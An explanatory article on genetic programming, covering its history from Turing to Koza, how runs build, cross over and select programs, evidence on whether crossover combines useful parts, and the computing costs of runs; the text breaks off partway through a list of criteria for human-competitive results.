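# Genetic programming: how it searches for programs, what it costs, and whether it could lead to general intelligence

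## What genetic programming is and where it came from

Genetic programming is a method for producing computer programs by imitating natural selection. The user writes a test and chooses the pieces that programs may contain, but does not write the program itself. The computer assembles a large batch of programs at random from those pieces, runs each one on the test, and makes new programs by altering the better scorers or splicing parts of them together. It then tests the new programs and repeats the cycle until a program passes or the search reaches a set limit on computation. Nearly every program in the first batch is useless, but some score slightly better than the rest, and selection can build on those.

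John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, did more than anyone else to establish the method. His encyclopedia article *Genetic Programming* (Koza, 1997) describes populations of thousands or millions of programs and runs that last dozens, hundreds or thousands of rounds.

Most of the vocabulary comes from biology. The *primitive set* contains the functions, variables and constants from which the computer may build programs. For a problem that calls for a formula, it might include addition, multiplication, the input x and a few numbers. *Fitness* is the score that determines which programs leave offspring. It usually summarizes performance over several test cases, such as inputs with known correct outputs. A *fitness evaluation* consists of running one program and scoring it on those test cases. It is the usual unit of computing effort because running and scoring programs tends to take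 up most of the computing. A *generation* is one round of scoring, selecting and producing new programs. *Crossover* makes a new program by putting part of one parent into another, and *mutation* makes one by changing part of a single parent.

*Computational effort* is Koza's estimate of how many fitness evaluations it takes to find a solution with a stated probability, often 99%. A *petacycle* is a measure of computer time equal to 10^15 ticks of a processor's clock. The number of arithmetic operations in a petacycle may be higher or lower than 10^15, since a processor may do more or less than one operation per tick.

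Genetic programming is a form of *program synthesis*, the automatic production of a program from a description or examples of what it should do. The evolutionary approach is distinctive in requiring little of the user, who must be able to score an attempt but need not know how to solve the problem. Because only the score guides the search, selection favours a program that scores well in an unintended way as much as one that solves the problem as intended. Scoring well in an unintended way is called *specification exploitation*.

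### Neighbouring methods

People often confuse genetic programming with several other methods that also breed a population of candidates and select among them by score, but the methods differ in what they evolve.

A *genetic algorithm* usually evolves a fixed-length string that encodes a solution to one problem. Suppose a haulage firm wants to plan its deliveries. A genetic algorithm would typically evolve a timetable for Tuesday's orders, and the firm would have to run it again for Wednesday's. Genetic programming would evolve a procedure that turns any day's orders into a timetable. Such a procedure is harder to find but more useful. It also has no natural length, so programs in the population differ in size and shape, both from each other and from their parents. Koza also stresses that a computer can run an evolved program directly, whereas the string in a genetic algorithm is a passive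 encoding.

Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and their co-workers developed *evolution strategies* in the 1960s and 1970s for engineering problems. These methods evolve lists of numbers and adapt the size of the random changes as the search goes on. *Neuroevolution* evolves neural networks, changing either the connection strengths alone or the wiring as well.

*Artificial life* is less closely related to genetic programming. It typically studies programs that copy themselves inside a simulated world, where no outside test is needed and whatever copies itself persists. *BEAGLE* (Forsyth, 1981) describes an early relative, the work of Barricelli, whose "organisms" were sequences of integers living in an array of cells. When two of them tried to expand into the same space, they played a game called Tac-Tix, with their number patterns read as moves, and the loser died. Survivors reproduced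 with random mutations, and after thousands of generations the population played Tac-Tix expertly. Much of the later work in artificial life has aimed at *open-ended evolution*, which keeps producing new and more complex forms without a fixed final goal, whereas ordinary genetic programming has a fixed goal and stops when it reaches it.

### From Turing to Koza

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, a report published only after his death. It lists three kinds of search that might lead to machine intelligence: intellectual, cultural, and "genetical or evolutionary". The last is a search for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion.

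Two years later Turing made a more specific proposal. He would build a simple "child machine", teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. The machine's structure would correspond to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it instead of relying on random mutations. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, points out that Turing did not envision a population or anything like sexual recombination.

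John Holland contributed the idea of evolving a population of candidate solutions. His 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* set out what is now called the genetic algorithm and also discussed evolving sequences of assembly code. But the strings used in a standard genetic algorithm were poorly suited to representing programs, and much of the work of the next decade went into finding a better representation.

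In 1980 Stephen Smith used a population of if–then rule lists that could vary in length, and he defined a form of crossover for them. He objected that the learning systems of the day used methods tied to one kind of task. In *Flexible Learning of Problem Solving Heuristics Through Adaptive Search* (1983), he tested his more flexible design on poker betting.

Forsyth, at the Polytechnic of North London, evolved tree-shaped rules for sorting cases into classes. His program kept a few dozen rules. In each generation it left the best quarter alone, added a random piece to each rule in the next quarter, cut a piece from each rule in the quarter below that, and deleted the rest. It replaced the deleted rules by joining parts of rules from the top half, then mutated a few rules outside the top eighth. The program slightly penalized longer rules, an early guard against what the field now calls *bloat*,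 growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness.

Forsyth's main trial used records of 113 heart patients, 70 of whom had lived. After 500 generations, the best rule predicted that a patient would survive if mean arterial pressure was at least 61 minus urinary output. It classified 81% of the patients correctly. Discriminant analysis, a standard statistical technique, classified 75% correctly with two formulas of seven variables each. Both figures come from the same patients used to produce the rules, so they are weak evidence of how well either method would work on new patients. Predicting survival for everyone would have been correct for 62%. The methods differed more in computer time than in accuracy. Discriminant analysis took 2.85 seconds, while Forsyth's program took almost two minutes per hundred generations, or nearly ten minutes to produce its best rule.

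There was some evidence that Forsyth's evolved rules worked on new data. One rule, which told Olympic sprinters from distance runners mostly by weight, classified 11 of 12 new medallists correctly. Evett (1987) reported a forensic trial for the UK Home Office in which Forsyth's system classified glass samples by their refractive index and chemical composition. In a blind test of only ten cases, it had a lower error rate than two standard techniques.

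Forsyth noted that his rules were really programs in a special-purpose language, so the system ought eventually to produce functions in Lisp, a general-purpose programming language long popular in AI research. He called that a distant goal and doubted whether his system, or anything like it, could handle Lisp's extra power.

Nichael Cramer (1985) took a step toward genetic programming by designing two small languages for evolving programs. In the first, a program was a list of statements that could call one another, and crossover did not work well on it. In the second, he wrote each called statement out in full inside the statement that used it. This turned the program into a tree, so crossover could exchange whole branches. Cutting a program at an arbitrary point usually breaks it, but a program with exchanged branches still runs, provided that every function can accept whatever any other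 piece returns. Cramer evolved programs that multiplied two numbers, a modest result, and he had to stop programs that ran too long.

In his 1992 book *Genetic Programming* (not the later article of the same title), Koza applied tree-shaped programs and branch-swapping to problems from many fields and included sample code readers could run. Holland, endorsing the book, called the result the first "non-trivial, nontailored set of examples of automatic programming" since the idea came up in the 1940s. This was an endorsement, not a review, but "nontailored" identifies what was new. Earlier researchers had mostly shown that evolution could solve a particular problem, while Koza argued that one method could solve nearly all of them.

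### Koza's two claims

In 2010 Koza restated the two main points of his book. The first is that "virtually all problems" in artificial intelligence, machine learning, automated learning and adaptive systems "can be recast as a search for a computer program". The second is that genetic programming "provides a way to successfully conduct the search" in the space of computer programs. The publisher's summary of the book is milder. It refers to "seemingly different problems from a variety of fields" instead of "virtually all problems", and it leaves out the word "successfully".

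Neither version mentions *general intelligence*, the ability to perform well across nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can do, but readers have understandably connected genetic programming with it. If a machine can be generally intelligent, then some program makes it so. If a search can find programs from a test alone, then people could build general intelligence without understanding how it works, given enough computing and a test that a generally intelligent program would pass. Forsyth had already made a related argument from biology, that AI researchers ought to consider natural selection as a way to produce artificial intelligence because it had produced natural intelligence.

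Almost any task with a checkable outcome can be recast as a search for a program that does it. Showing that the search can succeed is harder, because recasting the task does not make the program any easier to find.

In an extreme case, somebody might want a program that prints a particular twenty-digit password, with a test that awards one point for the right password and nothing for anything else. This can be framed exactly as a search for a program, and a very short program would solve it. But there are 10^20 possible passwords, and trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about three million years. Selection doesn't help, because every wrong program scores zero and so none is a better choice to breed from. If the test instead awarded a point for each digit in the right place, the password could be found in at most 200 guesses by working through one digit at a time.

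*Solution density* is the fraction of all allowed programs that solve the problem, and it sets the odds for blind guessing. The *fitness landscape* is how fitness varies as one step of crossover or mutation changes a program. Solution density was the same under both tests, but the fitness landscapes differed. Under the all-or-nothing test, the landscape is flat except for a single spike, while under the digit-by-digit test, fitness rises in steps towards a solution. Evolution can beat guessing only where the landscape has something like these steps, and whether it does is an open question for each new problem.

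The search can fail in other ways too. The primitive set may be too poor to express a solution. Each fitness evaluation may take so long that the computer has time for only a few thousand, which is a real concern if the test is of general intelligence and takes days to administer. Or programs may pass the test without having the ability it was meant to measure. So Koza's claim about searching is empirical, and it may hold for some problems and not for others. His 2010 count of 76 results that he rates as competitive with human work is good evidence that it holds for some. But a list of successes does not show how often the method fails, and most of these successes solve single, well-defined problems, such as designing an electrical circuit or a sorting procedure.

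### Evolving a whole system, or parts of one

There are two quite different things people may have in mind when they connect genetic programming with general intelligence.

They may mean evolving an intelligent system directly. The population starts as random programs, and everything the final system needs (memory, learning, perception, planning) has to arise during the search and be kept because it raises the score. This is the ambitious reading of Koza's claims, and every difficulty above applies fully to it.

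Or they may mean using evolution to improve parts of a system that people have built by other means. An engineer might evolve a faster version of one routine, or a better rule for adjusting a neural network during training, and leave the rest unchanged. The program to find is small, the starting point already works, and the test can be as simple as checking for the same answers in less time. If the whole system turns out to be generally intelligent, that will be mostly due to the other methods used to build it.

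Success at improving parts is therefore weak evidence that evolution could produce the whole. The distinction between improving parts and producing the whole is harder to apply to *language-model-guided evolution*, in which a language model writes the changed programs. This search starts with a great deal of programming knowledge, which the model learned from human-written text rather than through selection. In that respect it is closer to what Turing described in 1950 than to Koza's random changes, because the model takes the role of the experimenter who sees a weakness and thinks of a fix.

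The distinction between evolving one part of a system and evolving all of it also matters for safety. An *ethical constraint* is a limit people place on a system's behavior for the sake of those it affects, not to raise its score. When only one part is evolved, engineers can often put such limits in the surrounding system, which they designed and can inspect. If the whole system evolved, there is no designed part to hold them, so any regard for other people would have to come from the test or from limits someone added from outside.

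## One run, step by step

A run of genetic programming is a loop that changes little from problem to problem. The version below uses the default settings of ECJ, a popular software package for evolutionary search, as listed in *A Rigorous Evaluation of Crossover and Mutation in Genetic Programming* (White and Poulding, 2009).

1. Choose the primitive set and write the test that will supply each program's fitness.
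2. Create 1,024 random programs.
3. Run every program on the test cases and record its fitness.
4. Stop if a program solves the problem or 51 generations have passed, and return the best program found so far.
5. Otherwise, choose parents. To choose each one, draw seven programs at random and take the fittest.
6. Make the next generation. Crossover produces 90% of it, and the other 10% are unaltered copies of parents. No child may be more than 17 levels deep.
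7. Return to step 3.

A full run at these settings scores about 52,000 programs. The defaults come from Koza's work, and ECJ's developers did not tune them to particular problems. They omit mutation because Koza left it out of most of his early experiments, to show that the method could work without it and was not just random search. Many people followed him. Researchers who use mutation may apply it to between 1% and half of the children.

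### Building the first programs

Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree. The tree for x + 1 has a plus sign at the top, called the root, and two branches that end in x and 1. Variables and constants are called leaves because they sit at the ends of branches. A tree's depth is the number of steps from the root to the farthest leaf, which is 1 for x + 1.

The primitive set determines which programs the search can find. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can express any polynomial, but no finite combination of them gives the exponential function exactly, so a search limited to them could only approximate it. For most real problems the user can't be sure in advance that the set is sufficient, but adding a few extra functions usually does little harm.

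As with Cramer's trees, every function must also accept whatever any other piece returns. If all of them work on numbers, the main remaining danger is division by zero. The standard fix is "protected" division, which typically returns 1 when the divisor is 0. This makes x ÷ x equal 1 even when x is 0. Since x − x always equals 0, the search can make the useful constants 0 and 1 even if the user supplied none.

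The two basic ways to build a random tree are the *full* and *grow* methods. The full method picks functions until it reaches a set depth and then picks leaves, so every branch is equally long. With two-argument functions, a full tree of depth 2 has 7 nodes (functions and leaves together) and one of depth 6 has 127. The grow method picks from functions and leaves alike, so some branches end early. Its results depend heavily on the primitive set. If every primitive is equally likely to be picked, a third of grown trees will be a single leaf when the set has four functions and two leaves, rising to three-quarters when it has twelve leaves instead of two.

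Koza combined the two methods in *ramped half-and-half*, which builds half the trees with each method, over a range of depth limits. For a population of 1,000 and limits from 2 to 6, that means 100 full trees and 100 grown ones at each limit. A user who already has a rough solution can add it to the first population, but it will probably be far better than the random programs, so its descendants may take over the population within a few generations.

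### A crossover that works and one that doesn't

Suppose the target is x² + x + 1 and the primitive set is +, −, ×, ÷, x and 1. Fitness is the total absolute error at five values of x, so lower is better. Crossover copies one parent and replaces a branch of the copy with a branch from the other parent. The table shows two parents and two of their possible children.

| Program | x = −1 | x = −0.5 | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | Total error |
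|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 3 | 0 |
| Parent A: x + 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Parent B: x × x + 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Child 1: x + (x × x + 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 3 | 0 |
| Child 2: 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |

Child 1 is A with its constant 1 replaced by the whole of B, and it solves the problem. Child 2 is A with its x replaced by B's constant 1, and it is worse than either parent. Both children come from the same parents and the same operator, and only the choice of branches differs.

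A has three nodes and B has five, so there are 15 ways to put a piece of B into A. One solves the problem. Three reproduce A, because they replace x with x or 1 with 1. The other eleven are worse than A. The odds are better when a piece of A goes into B. Replacing any of B's three leaves with the whole of A gives the target, since (x + 1) × x + 1 also multiplies out to x² + x + 1.

In practice, crossover usually favors functions over leaves. More than half the nodes in a tree of two-argument functions are leaves, so choosing evenly would often just swap one leaf for another, as in six of the 15 cases here. Koza's rule is to choose a function 90% of the time and a leaf 10%. In this example, though, the rule cuts the chance of getting Child 1 from 1 in 15 to about 1 in 44, because Child 1 requires replacing a leaf in A.

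Mutation usually removes a branch too, but replaces it with a new random one. Some forms make smaller changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a times sign or slightly changing a constant.

Even an error of zero doesn't prove that the search has found the target. The product (x + 1)(x + 0.5)x(x − 0.5)(x − 1) is zero at all five test points, so a program that added it to x² + x + 1 would get a perfect score. At x = 2, however, that program would return 29.5 instead of 7. More test points would reveal this program's error, but they would make every fitness evaluation slower.

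### Choosing parents

Step 5 is called *tournament selection*. The computer draws k programs at random, and the fittest becomes a parent. Crossover needs two parents, so it takes two tournaments. Only the order of the scores matters, so a program that scores a thousand times better than its rivals gets no more children than one that scores barely better. This keeps one program with an unusually high score from producing most of the next generation, and selection still favors the better programs when scores are nearly equal.

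In a population of N programs, each draw misses the best one with probability 1 − 1/N. If programs go back into the pool after each draw, all k draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^k. The best program therefore enters a given tournament, and wins it, with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^k, which is roughly k/N when k is much smaller than N.

The same reasoning shows how quickly selection can use up diversity. Suppose the computer copied winners without altering them, and every copy of the best program beat everything else. After n generations, the expected share of copies would be about 1 − (1 − 1/N) raised to the power k^n. These are the figures for a population of 1,000:

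| k | Best program enters a given tournament | Best program misses all of 1,000 tournaments | Tournaments won by the top tenth | Generations until copies of the best pass 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 13.5% | 19% | 12 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 34% | 6 |
| 7 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 52% | 4 |

Real populations change more slowly than the last column suggests, because crossover and mutation keep altering the copies. But a larger k always means that fewer programs become parents. If those programs share a mistake, the population may lose the pieces needed to correct it. A small k preserves more variety, but it slows progress and wastes some programs, because tournaments sample some many times and others never. Xie and Zhang examine this waste in *Sampling Issues of Tournament Selection in Genetic Programming*. With k = 2, even the best program has a 13.5% chance of leaving no children in 1,000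 tournaments. Many systems prevent this by automatically copying the best program into the next generation, a practice called elitism.

It's hard to say in general which k is best. When White and Poulding tuned two algorithms on six small problems, allowing tournament sizes from 2 to 9, nine of the twelve tuned versions used the maximum. Strong selection evidently suited those problems, but it may not suit longer searches, which need the population to stay varied. A newer alternative, lexicase selection, compares programs on one test case at a time instead of on their total score.

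### Other ways to write a program down

Trees suit formulas well, but they are awkward for programs that use an intermediate result twice, because the tree must contain the whole calculation twice. There are several alternatives, and the choice of representation affects which programs are one step apart and therefore how easily evolution can get from one to another.

*Linear* genetic programming evolves a list of instructions that read from and write to a few storage slots, called registers. One list for the target would multiply x by x and store the answer, then add x to it, then add 1. Later instructions can reuse anything still in a register. Processors also work this way, so a system can evolve machine code directly and run it without a translator, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times faster than a translated tree. The system can also easily scan a list for instructions that have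 no effect on the output and skip them.

Cartesian genetic programming evolves a graph instead, usually with a fixed number of nodes. Each node applies a function to the inputs or to the results of earlier nodes, and any number of later nodes can use its result. This suits digital circuits, where one component often feeds several others. Typically, many nodes have no connection to the output. Mutations can accumulate in these nodes without affecting fitness, until a later mutation connects them and the program changes abruptly.

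*Push*, a language that Lee Spector designed for evolving programs, handles mixed data types by keeping a separate stack for each type, such as whole numbers or true-or-false values. An instruction takes its inputs from the top of the relevant stacks and leaves its result on a stack. If a stack holds too few values, the instruction does nothing, so programs can mix types without crashing. Code has its own stack too, so a program can build new code while it runs and then execute it. This allows loops, recursion and subroutines to evolve without the user planning for them. In some experiments, the programs have also contained the code for producing their own offspring.

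*Grammar-guided* systems instead restrict the search to programs that follow rules the user supplies. If the user is sure the answer is a repeating wave, for example, the rules might allow only programs of the form a × sin(b × t), and evolution would then search for a and b.

One popular version, *grammatical evolution*, stores a program as a list of whole numbers that determine which rules to apply. Suppose an expression can be x (option 0), 1 (option 1) or two expressions joined by an operator (option 2), and the operator can be + (option 0) or × (option 1). Each number is divided by the number of options available, and the remainder is the option used. The list 5, 9, 4, 7 then gives x + 1. The 5 leaves remainder 2, which gives the joined form, and then the 9 gives x, the 4 gives + and the 7 gives 1. If the 5 is changed to a 6, the whole program becomes x, and the rest of the list has no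 effect. The result is always legal, but a small change near the start of the list can alter everything after it.

Grammars make it easier to evolve code in an existing programming language and to use what the user already knows about the solution. They can also make the search harder. Forbidding a class of useless programs might remove some that the search would have passed through on the way to a good one, and the smaller space may not have a higher proportion of solutions.

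### Evolving subroutines

Human programmers usually write a calculation once, name it and call it whenever they need it. Koza's *automatically defined functions* are an attempt to let evolution do the same. Each program has a main tree and one or more extra trees, which the main tree can call like any other function. All the trees evolve together, and crossover normally swaps material only between corresponding trees.

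Suppose the task is to compute x^16. A plain tree of multiplications needs 16 copies of x and 15 multiplication signs, or 31 nodes. With a subroutine that squares its input, the main tree can call it four times in a row, starting with x. That takes five nodes in the main tree and three in the subroutine. The search has a much smaller program to find, but each change has a larger effect. Replacing the subroutine's multiplication sign with a plus sign makes it double its input, so the whole program computes 16x.

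In Koza's original design, the user decides how many subroutines a program has, how many inputs each one takes and which may call which. He later added operations that create, delete and reshape subroutines during the run. Many of these operations leave the program's output unchanged at first, so a new structure doesn't lower the program's fitness, and later changes can make use of it.

Evolution may not make good use of the subroutines it is given. The main tree may never call a subroutine, or may call it only once. The subroutine may contain a single variable, making it just another name for that variable. Selection acts on the score, and neat, reusable code scores no better than a messy program with the same output.

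Koza and his colleagues took the idea furthest in 1999 with the Genetic Programming Problem Solver, which combined a small set of general-purpose primitives with program structure that also evolved. In principle, the user had to supply little more than a fitness test for it to work on a very wide range of problems, but in practice it needed a very carefully designed test, an enormous amount of computing, or both. This is a serious difficulty for anyone hoping to reach general intelligence by specifying less and leaving more to evolution.

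### Does crossover combine useful parts?

Crossover produces most of the new programs in Koza's version of genetic programming, and the usual explanation for why it works is that it combines useful parts from different programs. If good parts can spread separately and then come together, the search can build a large program in stages. Otherwise, crossover may be little more than a complicated way of making large random changes.

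The worked example shows why crossover is appealing. Child 1 needed x × x + 1 in place of A's constant. Once crossover has picked that constant for removal, an even choice among B's five branches gives a one in five chance of getting the right piece. Mutation would have to build the piece from scratch. If it draws each symbol at random from the six primitives, the chance of getting x × x + 1 or 1 + x × x is about 1 in 3,900, though there are longer ways to write the same expression. But this comparison assumes that B is already in the population, and getting it there is the hard part.

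Holland had similarly argued that in genetic algorithms, short pieces that tend to raise fitness, called *building blocks*, spread through the population and combine into better solutions. The mathematics behind this idea concerns *schemata*, templates with some positions left open. For trees, a schema might be "x plus anything", which matches both A and Child 1.

Suppose m programs match a schema now. Let f be their average fitness, F the average for the whole population, p the fraction of children that crossover makes and d the chance that crossover breaks the match. In this formula, higher fitness is better and selection is proportional to fitness. The expected number of matches in the next generation is then at least

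m × (f / F) × (1 − p × d).

If matching programs are 20% fitter than average and p is 0.9, the formula guarantees growth only when d is below about 0.19. This limit matters more for trees than for fixed-length strings, because crossover can move a branch to a different position and change the size and shape of everything around it. The formula also leaves out new matches that crossover creates by accident. Later researchers developed exact versions of the formula for trees. These include the accidental matches but assume an infinite population.

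These theorems are sound, but they don't establish the building-block account. They describe how often a pattern should appear in the next generation, not whether a program with two good patterns will be better than a program with one. In the worked example, replacing A's constant with the whole of B solves the problem, but replacing A's x with it gives x² + 2, with an error of 5.0. So B's value as a part depends on the code around it.

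Experiments are a better guide here. In his 1992 book, Koza compared runs with and without crossover on one problem and found that crossover helped a great deal. White and Poulding point out that he gave few details and apparently used no statistical test.

A more revealing experiment keeps crossover but replaces the second parent with a random program. Terry Jones tried this on genetic algorithms in 1995 and called it *headless chicken crossover*. The size and manner of the change stay much the same, but the new material no longer comes from a program that selection favoured. If crossover works by combining good parts, performance should get worse. Angeline's *Subtree Crossover* (1997) compared two such variants with ordinary crossover on problems that included separating interlocking spirals and modelling sunspot data. Both variants did at least as well as ordinary crossover. Angeline concluded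 that crossover is best understood as a large mutation "restricted by population content".

This is good evidence that ordinary crossover gained little from its second parent on those problems, but it doesn't show that crossover never combines good parts. A random parent also brings in new material, which may help a population that has grown too uniform, and that benefit could offset a real loss of good parts. According to White and Poulding, Angeline also held the other settings fixed in a companion study of three problems, so a different population size or tournament size might have changed the result.

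To test how much the settings matter, Sean Luke and Lee Spector in 1997 compared crossover, mutation and blends of the two on four problems over a wide range of settings. Their 1998 paper, *A Revised Comparison of Crossover and Mutation in Genetic Programming*, corrected statistical flaws in that study and used three times as much data. Crossover had some advantage under the right settings, mainly larger populations, but the difference was surprisingly small. A larger population could help crossover by giving it more parts to combine, or just by providing the variety it needs to avoid producing copies of the parents.

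Others dropped crossover altogether. Chellapilla (1997), in *Evolving Computer Programs without Subtree Crossover*, used six kinds of mutation and did better than earlier published results on four simple problems. This is weak evidence, because the earlier systems may have differed in other ways. Harries and Smith (1997) made 58,100 runs on problems that included a polynomial and a simulated ant following a food trail. Some of their systems were hill climbers, which keep a change only if it doesn't lower the score. Replacing whole branches at random generally worked well, while very small mutations and crossing a program with itself generally did badly. On those problems, large changes with some new material seem to have been enough.

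White and Poulding's comparison is the most careful of these. They tested crossover against mutation on six standard problems, with about 52,500 fitness evaluations per run, and tuned each method separately for each problem. To tune the methods, they did two runs with each of 19,683 combinations of settings for crossover and 59,049 for mutation, which had one extra setting. They then ran each tuned version 500 times per problem.

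Crossover was clearly better on two of the six problems. One was finding the formula x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, and the other was the 11-multiplexer, a logic problem in which three inputs determine which of eight others the program should output. In a random pairing of one run from each method, with ties counted as half, crossover would come out ahead 76% of the time on the formula and 94% of the time on the multiplexer. On the other four problems the figures ranged from 49% to 59%, below the 64% that White and Poulding required for a meaningful difference. Their mutation method always inserted branches of a fixed depth, and a more flexible one might have narrowed the gap.

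The multiplexer result is too large to ignore. The building-block account may be roughly right for this problem, since a program that handles some of the eight cases gets partial credit and might combine well with one that handles others, but White and Poulding did not test that explanation. There is no good reason to assume that crossover will find and combine useful parts on a new problem.

*Semantic Building Blocks in Genetic Programming* (McPhee, Ohs and Hutchison, 2008) suggests why crossover so often gains nothing. It examines how crossover changes a program's output rather than its text. In the paper's runs, typically over 75% of crossovers could not perform any immediately useful search. One common cause was a *fixed context*, a place in a program where nothing crossover inserts can affect the result. For instance, if a program multiplies a branch by x − x, the product is zero whatever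 the branch contains. Runs with a high proportion of fixed contexts also tended to stop making progress.

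## How much computing a run needs

A run has to score every child, including the many that crossover changed to no purpose. The computing time is therefore roughly

population × generations × test cases × time per test.

At ECJ's default settings, a run scores about 52,000 programs. If each program is a formula tested on 100 cases, and each case takes a microsecond, the run takes about five seconds. If scoring each program requires simulating a machine, and each simulation takes a tenth of a second to compute, the run takes 87 minutes.

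It's hard to reduce one of these factors without causing another problem. Fewer test cases let more wrong programs pass, and a smaller population may lose the variety the search needs. The time per test also tends to rise during a run because programs usually get longer.

Scoring takes most of the time because the computer makes each child once but must run it on every test case. Scoring's share is largest when each test simulates something physical, such as a circuit or a robot.

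### Dividing the work among processors

Each program can be scored independently, so a thousand processors can score a thousand programs at once. *Building a Parallel Computer System for $18,000 that Performs a Half Peta-Flop* (Bennett, Koza and colleagues, 1999) describes the usual arrangement, the *island model*. Each processor creates, scores and breeds its own subpopulation. After each generation, it sends copies of a few programs to neighboring processors, with fitter programs more likely to be chosen, and receives a few from them.

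No processor waits for another. If programs from a neighbor are late, the processor fills their places with copies of programs it has just sent out. If two batches arrive from the same neighbor before the processor is ready for them, the later one may overwrite the earlier one. This loses a few programs but keeps every processor busy.

The processors exchange little data. Suppose each one holds 32,000 programs of 1,000 bytes and sends 2% of them in each of four directions every generation. That is 2,560 programs, or 2.56 megabytes. If a generation takes 15 minutes, ten processors together send about 227 kilobits per second, less than a four-hundredth of what a 1999 office network could carry. Bennett and colleagues report that the island model routinely achieves nearly 100% efficiency, meaning that ten processors do almost ten times the work of one. Koza's company, Genetic Programming Inc.,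 later built a cluster of 1,000 processors and said they spent under 1% of their time on communication.

A population divided into islands sometimes finds a solution after fewer fitness evaluations than a single large population would need. This is probably because a strong program can take over one island in a few generations but needs much longer to spread to the rest, so the population stays varied. The benefit doesn't require many processors, since one computer can simulate all the islands in turn.

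Running programs in parallel shortens a run, but the total amount of computing stays about the same. The time saved is limited because each generation has to follow the one before. Even with a processor for every program, a run of 100 generations takes at least as long as 100 evaluations in a row.

### Koza's measure of effort

The cost of one run is a poor guide to the cost of a solution, because many runs fail. Koza's *computational effort* allows for this. Let M be the population size and P the share of runs that succeed by generation i. If the runs are independent, the chance that R of them all fail is (1 − P)^R. To succeed with probability z, the user needs this chance to be no more than 1 − z, which gives

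R = ln(1 − z) / ln(1 − P), rounded up.

Generation 0, the random one, has to be scored too, so R runs take

I = M × (i + 1) × R

fitness evaluations. Computational effort is the lowest value of I over all generations i.

Suppose the population is 500, 20% of runs succeed by generation 30, and the user wants a 99% chance of success. Then ln(0.01) / ln(0.8) is 20.6, so the user needs 21 runs. Those runs take 500 × 31 × 21 = 325,500 evaluations. The table adds two stopping points, with invented success rates.

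| Stop after generation | Runs that have succeeded | Runs needed | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 90 | 495,000 |
| 30 | 20% | 21 | 325,500 |
| 50 | 24% | 17 | 433,500 |

If these were the only choices, the computational effort would be 325,500. Continuing each run to generation 50 would raise the success rate only slightly, so it would take less computing to stop at generation 30 and start again with new random programs.

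The measure is demanding because it requires near-certainty of success. Someone who repeated 31-generation runs until one worked would need five on average, or at most 77,500 evaluations, which is less than a quarter of the computational effort.

Published values for small problems run from tens of thousands to a few million. *Experimental Results and Analysis* gives figures for a variant called enzyme genetic programming. The lowest is 79,000 for a circuit that checks whether an even number of its three inputs are on, and 1,830,000 for the four-input version.

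These figures can be very rough because P is estimated from a limited number of runs. In the example, 20% might mean 10 successes in 50 runs. A 95% confidence interval for the true success rate then runs from about 11%, which corresponds to 604,500 evaluations, to about 33%, which corresponds to 186,000. So if a researcher changes the crossover method and the measured effort halves, the difference may be due to chance. With 100 successes in 500 runs, the range shrinks to roughly 270,000 to 400,000 evaluations. Choosing the lowest value of I can add further error, since that value may be lowest only by chance.

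A few papers have studied how reliable the computational effort measure is. *An Analysis of Koza's Computational Effort Statistic for Genetic Programming* (Christensen and Oppacher, 2002) examines it as a statistic, and *An Empirical Study on the Accuracy of Computational Effort in Genetic Programming* (Barrero, R-Moreno and colleagues, 2011) tests its accuracy by experiment. Walker, Edwards and Messom compared three ways of calculating a confidence interval for it and found that an approximate 95% interval is easy to produce, so reports of the measure should include one.

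Koza's formula counts every failed run as lasting for all its generations, even if the user could have seen early on that it was making no progress and stopped it. In his thesis, Walker proposed an alternative, "success effort", which can account for failed runs that use less computing.

### What 23 successful runs cost

Koza's group did not have enough computer time for hundreds of repeat runs on its harder problems, so it reported how much computing individual runs used, in petacycles. Bennett and colleagues added up the computer time for 23 runs that produced 14 results they considered competitive with human work. These are some of the runs, all on a 64-processor computer from 1995 with 80 MHz processors.

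| What the run produced | Time | Petacycles |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting network | 30 minutes | 0.009 |
| Low-pass filter of a type patented in 1917 | 2.3 hours | 0.042 |
| Program that identifies protein segments lying inside a cell membrane | 5.2 hours | 0.096 |
| Circuit that computes cube roots | 1.5 days | 0.669 |
| 96-decibel amplifier | 3.3 days | 1.470 |
| Temperature-sensing circuit | 9.9 days | 4.363 |
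| Robot controller | 15.3 days | 6.790 |
| Voltage reference circuit | 25.8 days | 11.412 |

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps that puts any list of a given length in order. A voltage reference circuit supplies a steady voltage even when conditions around it change.

The 23 runs averaged about 32.8 million fitness evaluations, 3.5 days and 1.5 petacycles. But the last three runs in the table used 63% of the petacycles. Without them the average falls to 0.65 petacycles, and the median for all 23 is 0.78. Total processor time divided by total evaluations is about 0.6 seconds per program scored, which explains why these runs took days when a formula-fitting run takes seconds.

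A new result would need more computing than these figures suggest, because they cover only the runs that succeeded. If one run in five succeeds, getting one result takes five runs on average. Earlier runs to find good settings or fix a bad test would add to that.

Bennett and colleagues noted that more than a dozen human-competitive results, including some from other groups, had each needed somewhere near 10^14 operations. One was a network for sorting 13 items, found by Juillé in 1995, that was smaller than the best in a standard 1973 textbook. They thought it reasonable to expect more such results from the same amount of computing, and they put the price of a ten-processor machine that could supply it at $18,134. An ordinary laboratory could therefore afford serious experiments. But the clustering near 10^14 may reflect the researchers' equipment more than the problems. Someone with a 1995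 computer who is willing to wait a few days will mostly report results that take a few days on that computer, because harder problems won't have produced a result by then.

### What counts as human-competitive

Koza and his colleagues call a result human-competitive if it meets at least one of eight criteria:

- (A) It matches or improves on a patented invention, or would qualify for a patent today.
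- (B) It is at least as good as a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new.
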